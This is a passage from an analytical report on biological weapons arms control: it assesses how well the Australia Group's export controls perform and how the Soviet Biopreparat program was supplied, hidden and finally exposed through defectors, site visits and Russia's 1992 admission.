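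The Australia Group cannot offer the same bargain for biological equipment, because there is no international biological inspectorate whose visits a buyer could accept. An individual exporter could require access in a sales contract or license, but that would normally cover only one machine in one building. The nuclear example suggests that export controls can help obtain inspections if an agency already exists to carry them out.

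Members also have little power over one another. The Group's secretariat cannot inspect a member's licensing office or a buyer's laboratory, and the arrangement has no penalties for a member that approves a sale it should have refused. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is also voluntary, shows what can happen as a result. In December 2000, 32 of its 34 members declared that a planned Russian shipment of nuclear fuel to India would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments. Russia sent the fuel the next month, and the other governments could do little more than protest.

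The members still hold that licensing is no substitute for the Convention. At their 2026 plenary, they encouraged progress in the Convention's working group, including on compliance and verification.

### Evidence on performance

Nobody has measured how much the Group has slowed or prevented biological weapons programs. The most detailed public review is still GAO's from 2002, and much of it concerns paperwork. It found that since 1996 the United States had refused 27 licenses to export goods on the Group's lists to countries including China, India and Syria, and had reported none of the refusals to the Group. The State Department argued that it had no duty to report them because the reasons for refusal were unrelated to chemical or biological weapons. The Group's secretariat said that members should report every refusal of a listed item.

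Other members also reported little. GAO found that in each of the four arrangements, between 45 and 65 percent of members had never reported a refusal. The Australia Group had 33 members at the time, which implies that roughly 15 to 21 of them had reported none. Some may have had no suspicious applications to refuse. But officials told GAO that several governments, including those of Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged exporters from applying when a refusal was likely. An informal refusal may stop a sale as well as a formal one, but the next country the buyer tries gets no warning.

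The no-undercut rule was almost impossible to audit because, without data on approvals, GAO could not tell whether members were approving sales that their partners had refused. One State Department official answered that the members were "self-policing" and that the rule depended on trust. Trust may be enough for close allies trying to keep equipment away from a third country, but it would be a weak basis for an agreement between rivals.

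The Group also distributed its refusal notices on paper. When GAO asked the State Department for the Group's documents, officials needed six months to search the filing drawers, but they could retrieve the Nuclear Suppliers Group's electronic notices in minutes. The filing system may well have improved since 2002, so these findings may not describe the Group today.

Some members are still slow to update their national lists. GAO found that some members of the export control arrangements took as much as a year to adopt agreed changes, which gave buyers time to look for a country that had not yet done so. BIS amended American regulations in December 2024 to reflect decisions from four Group meetings, two of them held in 2023, so part of that update was more than a year late (BIS 2024).

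A year's delay matters more for computers than for fermenters, because computer performance changes much faster. GAO described a dispute over computer controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Its members had agreed to control computers above 28,000 million theoretical operations per second. In January 2002 the United States announced that it would require licenses for sales to countries such as China, India and Russia only above 190,000, nearly seven times as high. Several members accused it of acting alone, but by September they had all agreed to the higher figure.

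GAO relied mostly on officials and outside experts to judge the actual effects. They said the Australia Group had made chemical weapons more expensive by cutting off some suppliers, and that some countries had stopped trying to acquire them as a result. GAO's review gives no comparable example for biological weapons. GAO also cautioned that governments were using other tools at the same time, so no one could attribute the successes to export controls alone. Neither the arrangements nor the governments it contacted had set criteria for judging effectiveness. The State Department replied that the review had revealed no shortcomings "of nonproliferation significance", but GAO disagreed.

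Later work has not supplied the missing measurement. Zanders, in *The Australia Group and the prevention of the re-emergence*, examines how the Group makes decisions and whether it can set global standards. Smith and colleagues examine how AI and shared digital ledgers could help with tasks such as classifying goods and authenticating documents. They note that biological transfers under export controls are increasing, especially transfers of software and technology, which can be sent abroad as email attachments. On its fortieth anniversary, the Australia Group (2025) called its work "a vital global good" but gave no figures.

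American licensing statistics are more specific but hard to interpret. In fiscal year 1998 BXA, the Commerce Department's export bureau at the time, received 509 applications to export biological agents, approved 484 and denied two (about 0.4 percent). In fiscal year 2001 it received 563, approved 460 and denied one (about 0.2 percent). The figures don't show whether weapons buyers stayed away because they expected a refusal, obtained licenses under false descriptions, or were rare among the applicants.

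BIS's annual report for fiscal year 2025 stated that American export controls had a "positive impact" by keeping sensitive goods from parties of concern. The bureau processed about 30,500 license applications of all kinds in calendar year 2025. To know that none of the approved goods reached such parties, it would have to track them after delivery, and with that many applications it could track only a small share.

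The best evidence would probably be a weapons program's own purchasing files, which would show who refused to sell and what the buyers did next. Such files rarely become available. UN inspectors reconstructed many of Iraq's biological purchases after the 1991 war, but most were made before the Group had biological controls.

### The dispute over discrimination

Some governments see the Group as rich suppliers deciding together what poorer countries may buy. They argue that its controls discriminate against developing countries and interfere with the peaceful exchange promised in Article X of the Convention. BXA reported this complaint in its account of the 1998 controls and called it incorrect.

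The members cite their duty under Article III and also answer that the controls have little effect on legitimate trade. American officials pointed to the tiny number of denials, and the secretariat states in the WTO chapter that the Group does not aim to favour its members' industries or hold back development elsewhere. Members argued in a statement from their 2002 meeting, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that "non-discriminatory" licensing lets legitimate trade expand without fear of proliferation. Australia (2026) told the chemical weapons organization in March that the lists strike the appropriate balance.

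The denial figures are fair evidence against the claim that the Group blocks a large share of trade, at least for American exports of biological agents, but they are a poor measure of how many sales fell through and don't capture the whole burden on buyers. A laboratory may wait months for a license, or a supplier may decide that a small order from a doubtful country is not worth the paperwork. In 2001, 102 of the 563 American applications ended in neither approval nor denial. BXA returned some applications without action that year, which can happen for harmless reasons, such as an incomplete form or a product that needs no license.

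The term "non-discriminatory" also needs qualifying, because the guidelines let officials treat destinations differently. They allow faster licensing for destinations with "consistently excellent" nonproliferation records, and they instruct officials to consider the capabilities and objectives of the buyer's country. According to the twentieth-anniversary history, the measures affect sales only to a small number of countries that show evidence of interest in chemical or biological weapons. A system that treated every buyer alike would be useless for this purpose. The dispute is over who decides which countries deserve suspicion, and on what evidence. At present each exporting government decides for itself, and the buyer's country cannot appeal to any international body.

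India has been on both sides of this dispute. At least one of the 27 sales that the United States refused between 1996 and 2002 was to India, and during the failed protocol negotiations India pressed for common criteria to govern national export controls. It joined the Group in 2018, which suggests that the Group will admit a former critic with a suitable licensing system. But the existing members had to agree unanimously, and countries outside the Group still have no vote on the lists that govern what they can buy from its members.

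## How the Soviet program was supplied and hidden

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but by the late 1960s the program had stalled. According to Zilinskas, this was probably because most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons mattered far more, and because Soviet biology was still recovering from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, did much to revive the program by pressing the leadership to apply the new techniques of genetic engineering to weapons. He may mainly have wanted money for biology. He supposedly remarked that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon.

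*Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson 2025) traces the modern program to a secret 1971 order from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers. In 1972, the year the Soviet Union signed the Convention, the Council of Ministers created a secret interagency council to supervise all the weapons work. A 1973 decree set up Biopreparat to carry out that council's decisions. Sources date Biopreparat's founding differently, perhaps because these orders were issued over several years.

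Zilinskas also describes a 1974 edict that launched a national effort to use biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Biopreparat's cover story was largely true, because the Soviet Union was building a civilian biotechnology industry. Much of the weapons program grew inside that industry.

### Organization and scale

Biopreparat officially belonged to the Main Administration of the Microbiological Industry, a civilian agency, but it worked for the Defense Ministry's 15th Directorate, which paid for it, supplied most of its staff and coordinated its work with the ministry's own biological institutes. Biopreparat's head was a lieutenant general, as Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov (1999) note in *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*.

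Several other ministries took part. The Ministry of Agriculture ran six sites that developed weapons against crops and livestock. About a dozen Ministry of Health institutes looked for germs that might make useful weapons, and five institutes of the Academy of Sciences did research. The KGB guarded the sites and spied on the staff. The Ministry of Justice provided special courts, judges and lawyers so that legal disputes at the weapons sites never reached ordinary courts.

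According to Smithson, the whole program had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. Roughly 30,000 of them worked in Biopreparat, 15,000 in the 15th Directorate, 10,000 under the Ministry of Agriculture and the remaining 10,000 or so elsewhere in the program. Smithson takes these outside estimates from 1990s studies by two researchers and from the memoir of Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, also counts 40 to 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

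The figure for Biopreparat is the hardest to interpret. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its staff split their work about evenly between new weapons and medicine. If so, 30,000 weapons workers would imply about 60,000 employees in total. Or the 30,000 may have included many people who worked only on vaccines and cures.

Researchers cannot settle such questions from official records, because the Russian government still keeps the records secret. Zilinskas adds that nearly everything outsiders know about the program comes from former Biopreparat employees, who lacked the clearance to learn about decisions made at the highest level. The officers who ran the military side have said nothing about it except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive.

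### Alibek's disputed claims

Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox for use against the United States and its allies. He also describes biological warheads for intercontinental missiles.

Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had such warheads. Its military had small bombs for aircraft to drop and spray tanks for medium bombers, and neither could reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska. He infers that the likely targets were China and NATO forces in and around Europe.

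Leitenberg accepts that stockpiles existed, since Politburo documents record proposals to destroy them. The quantities are less certain. His phrase "thousands of tons" refers to what the program's factories could have begun producing within a year of an order to prepare for war, not to material already in storage.

The dispute matters here because the main published statement about the program's foreign purchases also relies on Alibek. As a deputy director of Biopreparat, he was probably better placed to know about its purchasing than about missile warheads, which were the military's responsibility. Even so, his memory alone is weak evidence about either.

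### How the cover worked

Many Biopreparat factories sold real veterinary and pharmaceutical products at home and abroad. By the 1980s the organization was responsible for most of the Soviet Union's biotechnological production, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An outsider who heard that a Biopreparat plant was expanding could have assumed it was for civilian production.

The best-documented example is the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Construction began in 1982 next to Progress, a civilian biotechnology factory that provided the weapons plant with heat, electricity, trained staff and a cover. The weapons plant was publicly known only by a post office box number. It also did some civilian work on vaccines, medicines and herbicides, and it gave Progress an improved method of making ethanol.

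Stepnogorsk never ran at full capacity. Bozheyeva and colleagues describe it as one of six standby plants in Biopreparat, which planners intended to use only during a "special time", their term for mobilization for total war. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such plants across the whole program. A standby plant is hard to detect because it may do little or nothing illegal in peacetime. Its spare capacity could be a reserve for war or the result of bad planning, which was common in the Soviet economy.

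American intelligence had reports of a similar scheme before the Soviet Union collapsed. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985), an interagency memorandum on biological and chemical warfare, described research institutes that would hold small seed cultures until a war and then send them to designated civilian factories. The factories could probably switch to weapons production in days to weeks, so the Soviet Union would not need a large long-term stockpile of the new agents. This is compatible with Leitenberg's finding that the stockpiles of 1990 held only older strains without genetic modification.

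Secrecy inside the program was as important as the cover outside it. Smithson describes several levels of clearance. Most new scientists began with ordinary-looking research on viruses or bacteria, under rules against talking to colleagues in the next laboratory. At the second level, they were told that their work would help defend the country against an American weapons program. They learned that the work was offensive only at the third level, and received details of particular weapons only at the fourth. Few people knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. Zilinskas writes that the program had a higher classification than nuclear weapons because the Convention was about to make it illegal.

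Many of the scientists lived in closed cities that were not marked on maps, and only a few of the most trusted could travel abroad. This made it hard for foreigners to meet people who could have told them about the program.

The story about an American program was false, but few Soviet scientists could check it. The United States had destroyed its stockpile in front of journalists. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American weapons buildings, which were becoming cancer laboratories, and the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial. Leitenberg reports that until mid-1971 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its program. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that this deception did not drive the Soviet decision. It was still very foolish to attempt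 it while negotiating a ban without inspections.

At Stepnogorsk, the areas for filling and storing weapons were in concrete bunkers that looked from outside like small grassy hills, although a railway spur ran to the storage bunkers. Open-air testing was harder to disguise, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) included a map of the suspected test site in the Aral Sea. The booklet's section on the program's organization covered the army's Chemical Troops but did not mention Biopreparat. The agency may have known much more than it put in an unclassified booklet, but the civilian side of the program was evidently less conspicuous than the military side.

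### Where the supplies came from

Smithson concludes that the program ran mainly on domestic resources, though the Ministry of Trade covertly bought equipment and animals, and the KGB obtained exotic strains of germs. Smithson has visited 16 former weapons sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the program's scientists, but on this point cites only Alibek's memoir and names no suppliers or quantities.

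The conclusion is plausible because the Soviet Union already had a huge fermentation industry. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency, it had the world's largest industry for single-cell protein, a livestock feed made from microorganisms, and produced more than a million tons a year. Zacharia, Kvarme and Chediak (1987), in *Export Controls in the Biotechnology Industry*, also thought that the Soviet Union probably led the world in developing single-cell protein. A country with this experience would have had engineers who could build and run large fermenters.

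This evidence is indirect, though. Tanks for animal feed do not need to protect their operators from deadly germs, so experience with them does not prove that Soviet factories could easily make tanks that do. Some of the feed industry's equipment may also have been foreign.

In its memorandum, the CIA judged that Western technology had been "central to the rapid progress" of Soviet biotechnology. The United States was no longer the main direct supplier, because other Western countries had increasingly taken its place as sources of research equipment and materials. The CIA thought a cutoff of U.S. technology might slow Soviet research for a time, but did not expect it to be a permanent obstacle.

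Smithson and the CIA may both be right, because the CIA was assessing Soviet biotechnology in general, with an emphasis on research. Soviet scientists were weakest in genetics after the Lysenko years and most needed help there. The most likely explanation is that Soviet industry supplied most of the buildings, staff and bulk materials, while the West supplied much of the knowledge and some of the laboratory equipment. This is an inference, and nobody has published figures that would confirm it.

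Much of that knowledge would have left no customs record. The CIA listed scientific journals, exchanges of scientists, Western databases and clandestine methods among the Soviet sources. Soviet researchers could avoid much expensive trial and error by starting from Western results.

Apart from the report of large East German fermenters, there are only a few clues about particular suppliers. Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* draws on interviews with British bioscience companies that had dealings with Biopreparat. But those dealings may not have included sales, and any equipment the companies did sell could have gone to a factory making ordinary medicines.

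### What the Western embargo covered

Western governments were already monitoring trade with the Soviet Union in these years. They coordinated their controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members were Japan and nearly all the NATO countries. CoCom aimed to deny communist countries military technology and strategic materials. It kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use items, according to the National Academies. Membership was voluntary, and each government carried out the committee's decisions through its own policy.

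These lists hardly covered biology. The Office of Technology Assessment (1984), a research agency of the US Congress, reported in *International Technology Transfer, Investment, and Trade* that they did not "include biotechnology products as such". CoCom's controls on toxic substances and commercial chemicals might have covered a few relevant goods, but the office saw no sign that biotechnology companies would find them restrictive. It also found that national controls varied widely.

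| Country | Biotechnology exports under control, about 1984 |
|---|---|
| United States | Most live viruses and bacteria, to every country except Canada |
| West Germany | Certain biological warfare materials, including some microorganisms |
| France | Materials usable in biological warfare, and related technical data |
| Japan | Bacterial agents for military use |
| United Kingdom | No biotechnology products |
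| Switzerland (outside CoCom) | None |

The comparison mainly covered germs, medicines, chemicals and technical data. The controlled biotechnology products did not include fermenters, although general industrial categories may have covered some equipment. A British company selling a fermenter to a Soviet vaccine factory would probably not have needed a license on biological grounds.

American officials were becoming more worried. The Defense Department drew up a list of militarily critical technologies that covered know-how for making vaccines and building high-containment laboratories, but as of 1984 the government had not added the list to the export rules. By 1987, Zacharia and colleagues write, the department was proposing to add machines that read or assemble DNA and proteins. The United States could not have controlled the most important equipment alone, because Europe and Japan were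 ahead of it in fermentation.

CoCom's main target was the Soviet Union, but its lists mostly omitted equipment useful to a biological weapons program. It is therefore a poor test of trade monitoring, and its failure to expose Biopreparat is not strong evidence that a better list would also have failed.

### If today's lists had applied

The table below gives a reasoned guess at what would have happened if today's Australia Group lists and guidelines had applied from 1975 to 1989 and the main Western exporters of the time had enforced them. It is based on the kinds of goods the program used, because there is no public ledger of its foreign orders.

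| Item | License needed? | Plausible cover story | What exporters would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western fermenter of 20 liters or more, able to contain dangerous germs | Yes | Vaccines, animal medicines or insulin | What the tank held after delivery |
| East German fermenter | No, because the seller was outside the Group | None needed | The whole sale |
| Soviet-made fermenter | No | None needed | Its existence |
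| Complete high-containment laboratory from the West | Yes | Research on plague and other natural diseases | Which experiments went on inside |
| Listed germ strain | Yes, if sold openly | Vaccine research | Strains that the KGB smuggled or Soviet institutes collected at home |
| Laboratory animals | No, unless a catch-all control applied | Drug testing | Most or all of the sales |
| Published research | No | Ordinary science | How weapons scientists used it |

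Modern lists would have covered more than CoCom's did. Besides fermenters, they include complete high-containment laboratories and certain centrifugal separators, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's guidance for American exporters, *Equipment Capable of Use in Handling Biological Materials*. The main production building at Stepnogorsk had ten fermenters of 20,000 liters each, a thousand times the current threshold. Under modern lists, a Western manufacturer would have needed a license to sell the Soviet government even one of them.

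A licensing officer would then have asked what the tank was for, and insulin production would have been a credible answer. In 1989, specialists from a Moscow institute prepared technical documents for making human insulin at Stepnogorsk, drawing on detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. That plan was apparently genuine, part of an effort to convert some production lines to civilian use. A few years earlier, a buyer could have supported a license application with real engineering documents for a similar plan, even without intending to carry it out.

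The delivery address would have been a weaker point, since an order from a numbered post office box should have worried any competent official. But the buyer could have named Progress, a working civilian factory next door, as the final user. An end-use check might then have found the tank at Progress, and the Soviet authorities could have moved it afterward.

Officials would probably have refused many applications whatever the cover story, because from 1980 the United States was openly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Convention. Refusals might have slowed the program, but they would not have shown which orders were for weapons plants, because an official could have refused an order for a vaccine plant on exactly the same grounds.

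License applications could also have helped intelligence agencies, because they would have included the names of institutes and the technical specifications of equipment. An analyst might have noticed a vaccine factory asking for unusually strict containment, and a Western engineer installing a machine might have come back with suspicions. The lists would have been useful in these ways even though they could not have proved a violation.

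The analyst would have struggled to decide how much equipment was too much. Biopreparat produced most of the country's biotechnology, so its orders would have resembled those of an entire national industry, and a large country can use many fermenters for peaceful purposes. Domestic production of equipment would have made the records misleading as well as incomplete. If a plant had ten equal tanks and had imported only one, even perfect licensing records would have shown only a tenth of its capacity, and an official could easily have mistaken it for a small vaccine plant.

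The most incriminating parts of Stepnogorsk were its lines for filling small bombs and a steel chamber for testing munitions on animals. Bozheyeva and colleagues do not say where that equipment came from, but the Soviet arms industry could presumably have made it. A foreign government would have been unlikely to learn about it from trade records and would have needed access to the site or an informant who had worked there.

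## What exposed the Soviet program

Western governments eventually got both informants and access, but only after the modern program had been running for about 18 years. American intelligence agencies had suspected long before then that the Soviet Union was working on biological weapons. They did not know how big the program was or that a supposedly civilian organization ran much of it, and they had nothing they could publish that would have convinced a skeptic. A defector revealed much of the program's scale in 1989, and the strongest public proof came in 1992, when the Russian government confessed.

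### Suspicion before 1979

American analysts were looking at the right island by the 1950s. German intelligence files pointed to Vozrozhdeniye, in the Aral Sea, as a biological test site, and overhead photographs in 1957 showed buildings and security that suited a military facility. But in a 1965 intelligence report, which Smithson describes, analysts declined to call it a biological test site. Its test grids looked small and poorly defined, it had no sophisticated airstrip, and it did not resemble the proving grounds that the United States used for its own weapons. Caution was reasonable based on photographs alone, although the analysts were assuming that a Soviet test site would look like an American one. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency still called the island only a "candidate" site.

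In 1969 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was studying how to make germs more virulent and keep them potent in the air, and that it had some ability to retaliate in kind against a biological attack. The agency thought Soviet commanders doubted the value of such weapons because their effects were slow and unpredictable and the general population was vulnerable to them. It also expected political considerations to weigh heavily against using them first. President Nixon had this analysis when he ended the American program that November.

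Smithson writes that the CIA was "far off the mark". That seems a little harsh, since much of the evidence Smithson gives about Soviet war plans comes from Alibek and concerns the late 1980s. The decree that launched the modern program came two years after the estimate, and Smithson also writes that Soviet military leaders considered biological weapons less important in the late 1960s. The CIA may have described the program fairly well as it was in 1969. The estimate then became badly outdated, and the United States had no reliable way to notice without access to Soviet laboratories.

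### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was plausible, because people can catch anthrax by eating infected meat or through a cut in the skin. People rarely catch it by inhaling it in nature, but a biological weapon would normally infect them that way.

By March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims and learned that the symptoms did not fit anthrax caught through food or the skin. According to the agency's assessment, there had been a loud bang at a military complex in the city. Four days later, seven or eight reservists who had been inside the complex died of anthrax in the lungs within hours of reaching a hospital. About ten days after the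 incident, a district epidemiologist told local doctors that meat was the cause.

The authorities vaccinated residents and killed stray animals, which they might have done even if contaminated meat had caused the outbreak. But they also bulldozed or repaved large parts of the military complex, and it is hard to see how that would have protected anyone from contaminated meat.

The United States had good grounds for its accusation, but its evidence came from informants it could not name, and foreign investigators could not examine the site. The Soviet government kept to its story about contaminated meat throughout the 1980s.

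Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, whereas an airborne leak would have made people ill downwind of the source. To tell which explanation was right, investigators needed to go to the city and ask the victims' families where the victims had been. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and colleagues did so after the Soviet collapse and published their results in 1994. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military complex, and livestock had died farther along the same line. Smithson, citing this study and Alibek's memoir, writes that about 100 grams of dried anthrax escaped because nobody had replaced a ventilation filter, and that it killed dozens of people.

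A scientific refutation of the cover story was thus not published until 15 years after the outbreak. Sverdlovsk was also a military site, so even someone who had understood the accident in 1979 would not have learned about Biopreparat from it.

### American estimates in the 1980s

The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote about Sverdlovsk again in its 1986 booklet. It said that a pressurized system had probably exploded and released 10 kilograms of dried anthrax, about a hundred times the amount that Smithson gives. The agency was right about the main point, that anthrax had escaped into the air from a military institute, but it was probably wrong about the mechanism and the quantity.

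Other American reports from the decade had a similar mixture of good judgment and overreach. Intelligence agencies identified at least seven military facilities in the program and worked out that an interagency science council supervised it. They also concluded from Soviet scientific papers that the Soviet Union was trying to genetically engineer germs. Later evidence supported all of this. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control, thought the estimates had never had much credibility because "they went beyond the evidence too many times".

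MacEachin questioned how much the analysts could support, and his complaint stands even though many of their guesses proved correct. If an agency can't show how it reached a conclusion, outsiders can't easily tell its sound findings from its mistakes. A Soviet diplomat could point to the weakest claim and dismiss the rest. Many British and American officials also had reason to doubt the claims because they believed that countries with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

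### What the defectors added

Vladimir Pasechnik directed the Institute of Especially Pure Biopreparations, a Biopreparat laboratory in Leningrad. In October 1989 he defected during a business trip to Britain. Urban (1993) published Pasechnik's first interview in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*. The interview covered the institute's work and its place in the larger organization.

The institute had an explosive chamber and aerosol test rooms, where its scientists measured what concentrations of germs would do the most harm. Because the institute was in the middle of a city, they used harmless vaccine strains. Biopreparat's site at Obolensk, near Moscow, produced the real plague and anthrax, and a third laboratory in Siberia worked on lethal viruses. From 1985 the Leningrad scientists worked intensively on plague, and Pasechnik said the aim was a strain that would resist the antibiotics Western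 doctors might use.

Western intelligence had lacked this information. A Leningrad laboratory growing vaccine strains would have looked like a vaccine laboratory in photographs, published papers and purchase records. Only someone who had seen its secret instructions could explain what the experiments were for. Pasechnik had learned the program's aims from top-secret documents sent to the institute, but he did not learn that the work broke a treaty until after he defected.

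The British and American governments now knew about the civilian arm but kept most of what they knew to themselves. In March 1990 they jointly asked the Soviet government to end the program. By Leitenberg's count, British and American leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and the Soviet foreign minister to shut it down as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied the program existed, although Politburo documents show he knew about it.

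The British press did not print Pasechnik's name until Urban's interview, more than three years after the defection. The governments probably wanted to protect their source and avoid weakening Gorbachev, who was also dealing with German reunification and the collapse of the Warsaw Pact. They knew privately about a major treaty violation for about two years before any public admission.

Alibek, who defected in 1992, knew far more about the program than Pasechnik because he had been Biopreparat's deputy director. He gave the CIA details of production, weapons, war plans, the standby factories and the genetic engineering. American officials were slow to accept some of what he said. One scientist from the US Army's infectious disease institute dismissed his account of making germs more virulent and resistant to known medicines as "sheer fantasy". Officials began to take his account seriously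 only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the interviews. Serguei Popov, another Soviet weapons scientist who moved to the United States, said that intelligence officials waited eight years to question him, and then asked mainly whether other countries might get weapons from four former Soviet sites.

Defectors can also exaggerate. The CIA and the Defense Department concluded that Alibek had overstated how much material the Soviet Union made or could make each year. But Americans who later visited Stepnogorsk under Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US program that helped dismantle Soviet weapons facilities, saw an enormous plant. Smithson writes that its main production building could have made 300 metric tons of anthrax in ten months. This supports Alibek's general account of Soviet capacity, but it does not show how much anthrax the Soviet Union produced.

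### Whether trade data helped

Most of the confirmation came from people who defected or visited the sites. Smithson lists three ways outsiders confirmed the Soviet program: defectors, British and American site visits, and Cooperative Threat Reduction. Smithson does not list trade data, and Leitenberg and Urban do not mention it as a source of the exposure either.

The decisive evidence came from the defectors and visitors, who described what went on inside the laboratories. Some purchase records may also have helped intelligence agencies in ways that are still secret, but Western governments had few licensing records on biological goods to search before 1990.

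Trade information seems to play some part today. The State Department (2025) reports that in 2024 the United States sanctioned three organizations and two people involved in buying items for military institutes in Russia's chemical and biological weapons programs. Somebody had evidently traced those purchases, but American officials already suspected the institutes. Looking for orders from a known weapons laboratory is much easier than working out from orders alone that an unknown laboratory makes weapons.

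### The site visits of 1991 to 1994

After Pasechnik's defection, the Politburo approved a plan to invite British and American experts to facilities that staff had carefully cleaned. In a separate document, Gorbachev ordered weapons development and production to resume after the visitors left. Employees at the listed sites memorized cover stories and hid any incriminating equipment they could move.

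In 1991, 1993 and 1994 the experts saw seven facilities:

- research institutes at Obolensk, Lyubuchany, Koltsovo and Leningrad
- a veterinary virology institute at Pokrov
- chemical plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk

The preparations did not work very well, because much of the evidence was part of the buildings. The visitors found aerosol test chambers, some built to withstand explosions, as well as unusual milling equipment and hardened structures protected by banks of earth. In some places the containment was much stricter than the work their hosts described required. The visitors also learned that scientists were doing research with smallpox, which the World Health Organization had declared eradicated in 1980. They concluded that their hosts were misrepresenting the work on plague.

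Some of this equipment could have had a peaceful use. For example, a vaccine developer may need to expose animals to an aerosol to test whether a vaccine protects them against airborne infection. Setting off explosives in a chamber containing germs is much harder to justify on medical grounds. The visitors could also ask what a room was for and compare the answer with what they saw, which an official reading a license application cannot do.

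The visits are good evidence that biological inspections can be useful, but they did not test how well inspectors do without leads. Pasechnik had run the Leningrad institute and presumably told British officials about its explosive chamber before anyone went there. A team sent to a randomly chosen vaccine plant would have known much less about what to look for.

The visitors also saw only seven of the 40 to 50 sites that researchers think the program had, and none of the seven belonged to the Defense Ministry. The findings did not lead to decisive action. In Smithson's view, Britain and the United States never put enough political or economic pressure on Moscow to force it to close the program.

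### Yeltsin's confession and the Trilateral Statement

The Russian government provided the clearest public proof. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin conceded that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention. Leitenberg writes that the United States forced this admission. Yeltsin banned the offensive work in April. That September Grigory Berdennikov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the Soviet Union "was violating this convention" and that the offensive program had continued until March 1992. Russia also gave the United Nations a declaration that named Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo among the places involved.

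A confession is very strong evidence, but a treaty can't depend on getting one. The confession about the Soviet program came after the Soviet state had collapsed and a new leader had taken office with good reasons to cooperate with the West.

It also did not settle whether the work had stopped. In August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that parts of the program were continuing "covertly and without [Yeltsin's] knowledge". According to their letter, which Urban obtained, the work included preparing to mass-produce a plague strain resistant to 16 antibiotics. Pasechnik had said the experiments on resistant plague were unfinished in 1989, so the two governments must have had later information.

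Berdennikov told Urban that the Russian foreign ministry did not really know what Biopreparat was doing. When ministry officials asked, he said, Biopreparat denied any offensive work, "So what can we do?" In December 1992 Urban visited Pasechnik's old institute, where the new director insisted that it had never been directly involved in making biological weapons, although the government in Moscow had already confirmed the institute's role. A scientist there whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

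In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia promised the other two access to the Defense Ministry's biological facilities. The three governments then had to agree on how the visits would work. Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators obstructed these talks from 1993 until they ended in 1996. President Yeltsin had lost interest, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. The military officials who had run the program remained in their posts, and no outside body could force them to grant the access Yeltsin had promised.

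American and European aid programs paid to convert Biopreparat's former civilian sites, along with the Agriculture Ministry's sites, to peaceful work. The programs brought foreigners into the buildings, and Leitenberg reports that this assured outsiders that the facilities were doing legitimate research and business. But three major military laboratories remained closed, and in 2014 Leitenberg wrote that there was no way of knowing whether they still had an offensive program.

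This contrast is some of the best evidence that access can reassure outsiders. Both groups of sites came from the same program and had employed many of the same kinds of scientists, but the ones outsiders stopped worrying about were mainly those they could visit. But access was not the only difference between them. The army may have kept its laboratories closed because it still had something to hide, while the civilian institutes badly needed foreign money and had less reason to refuse visitors.

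### Russia's denials and the current dispute

Russian officials began to retreat from the confession almost immediately. In its 1992 declaration under the Convention, Russia said the Soviet program had never achieved anything of military significance because its methods, equipment and materials were poor. Its diplomats went back to blaming the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat. Zilinskas writes that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior officials have claimed that the Soviet program was purely defensive and never broke international law.

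The United States does not accept this. In its April 2025 report on arms control compliance, the State Department assessed that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons program in violation of the Convention. It wrote that Russia had "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet program. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

The public part of the American case relies heavily on what Russia has failed to disclose. Russia's yearly declarations repeat that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefense research, and they have never included the Defense Ministry's sites. A Russian law makes it a crime to reveal information about the Soviet program. The United States also cites expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once studied viruses for use as weapons.

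These facts justify suspicion, but a modern virology institute could also serve biodefense, and a government may hide legitimate military research. The State Department presumably has better evidence that it cannot publish. Other governments have to decide how far to trust the department, much as they did with the American estimates of the 1980s. The report records no discussions with Russia in 2024 about the violation.

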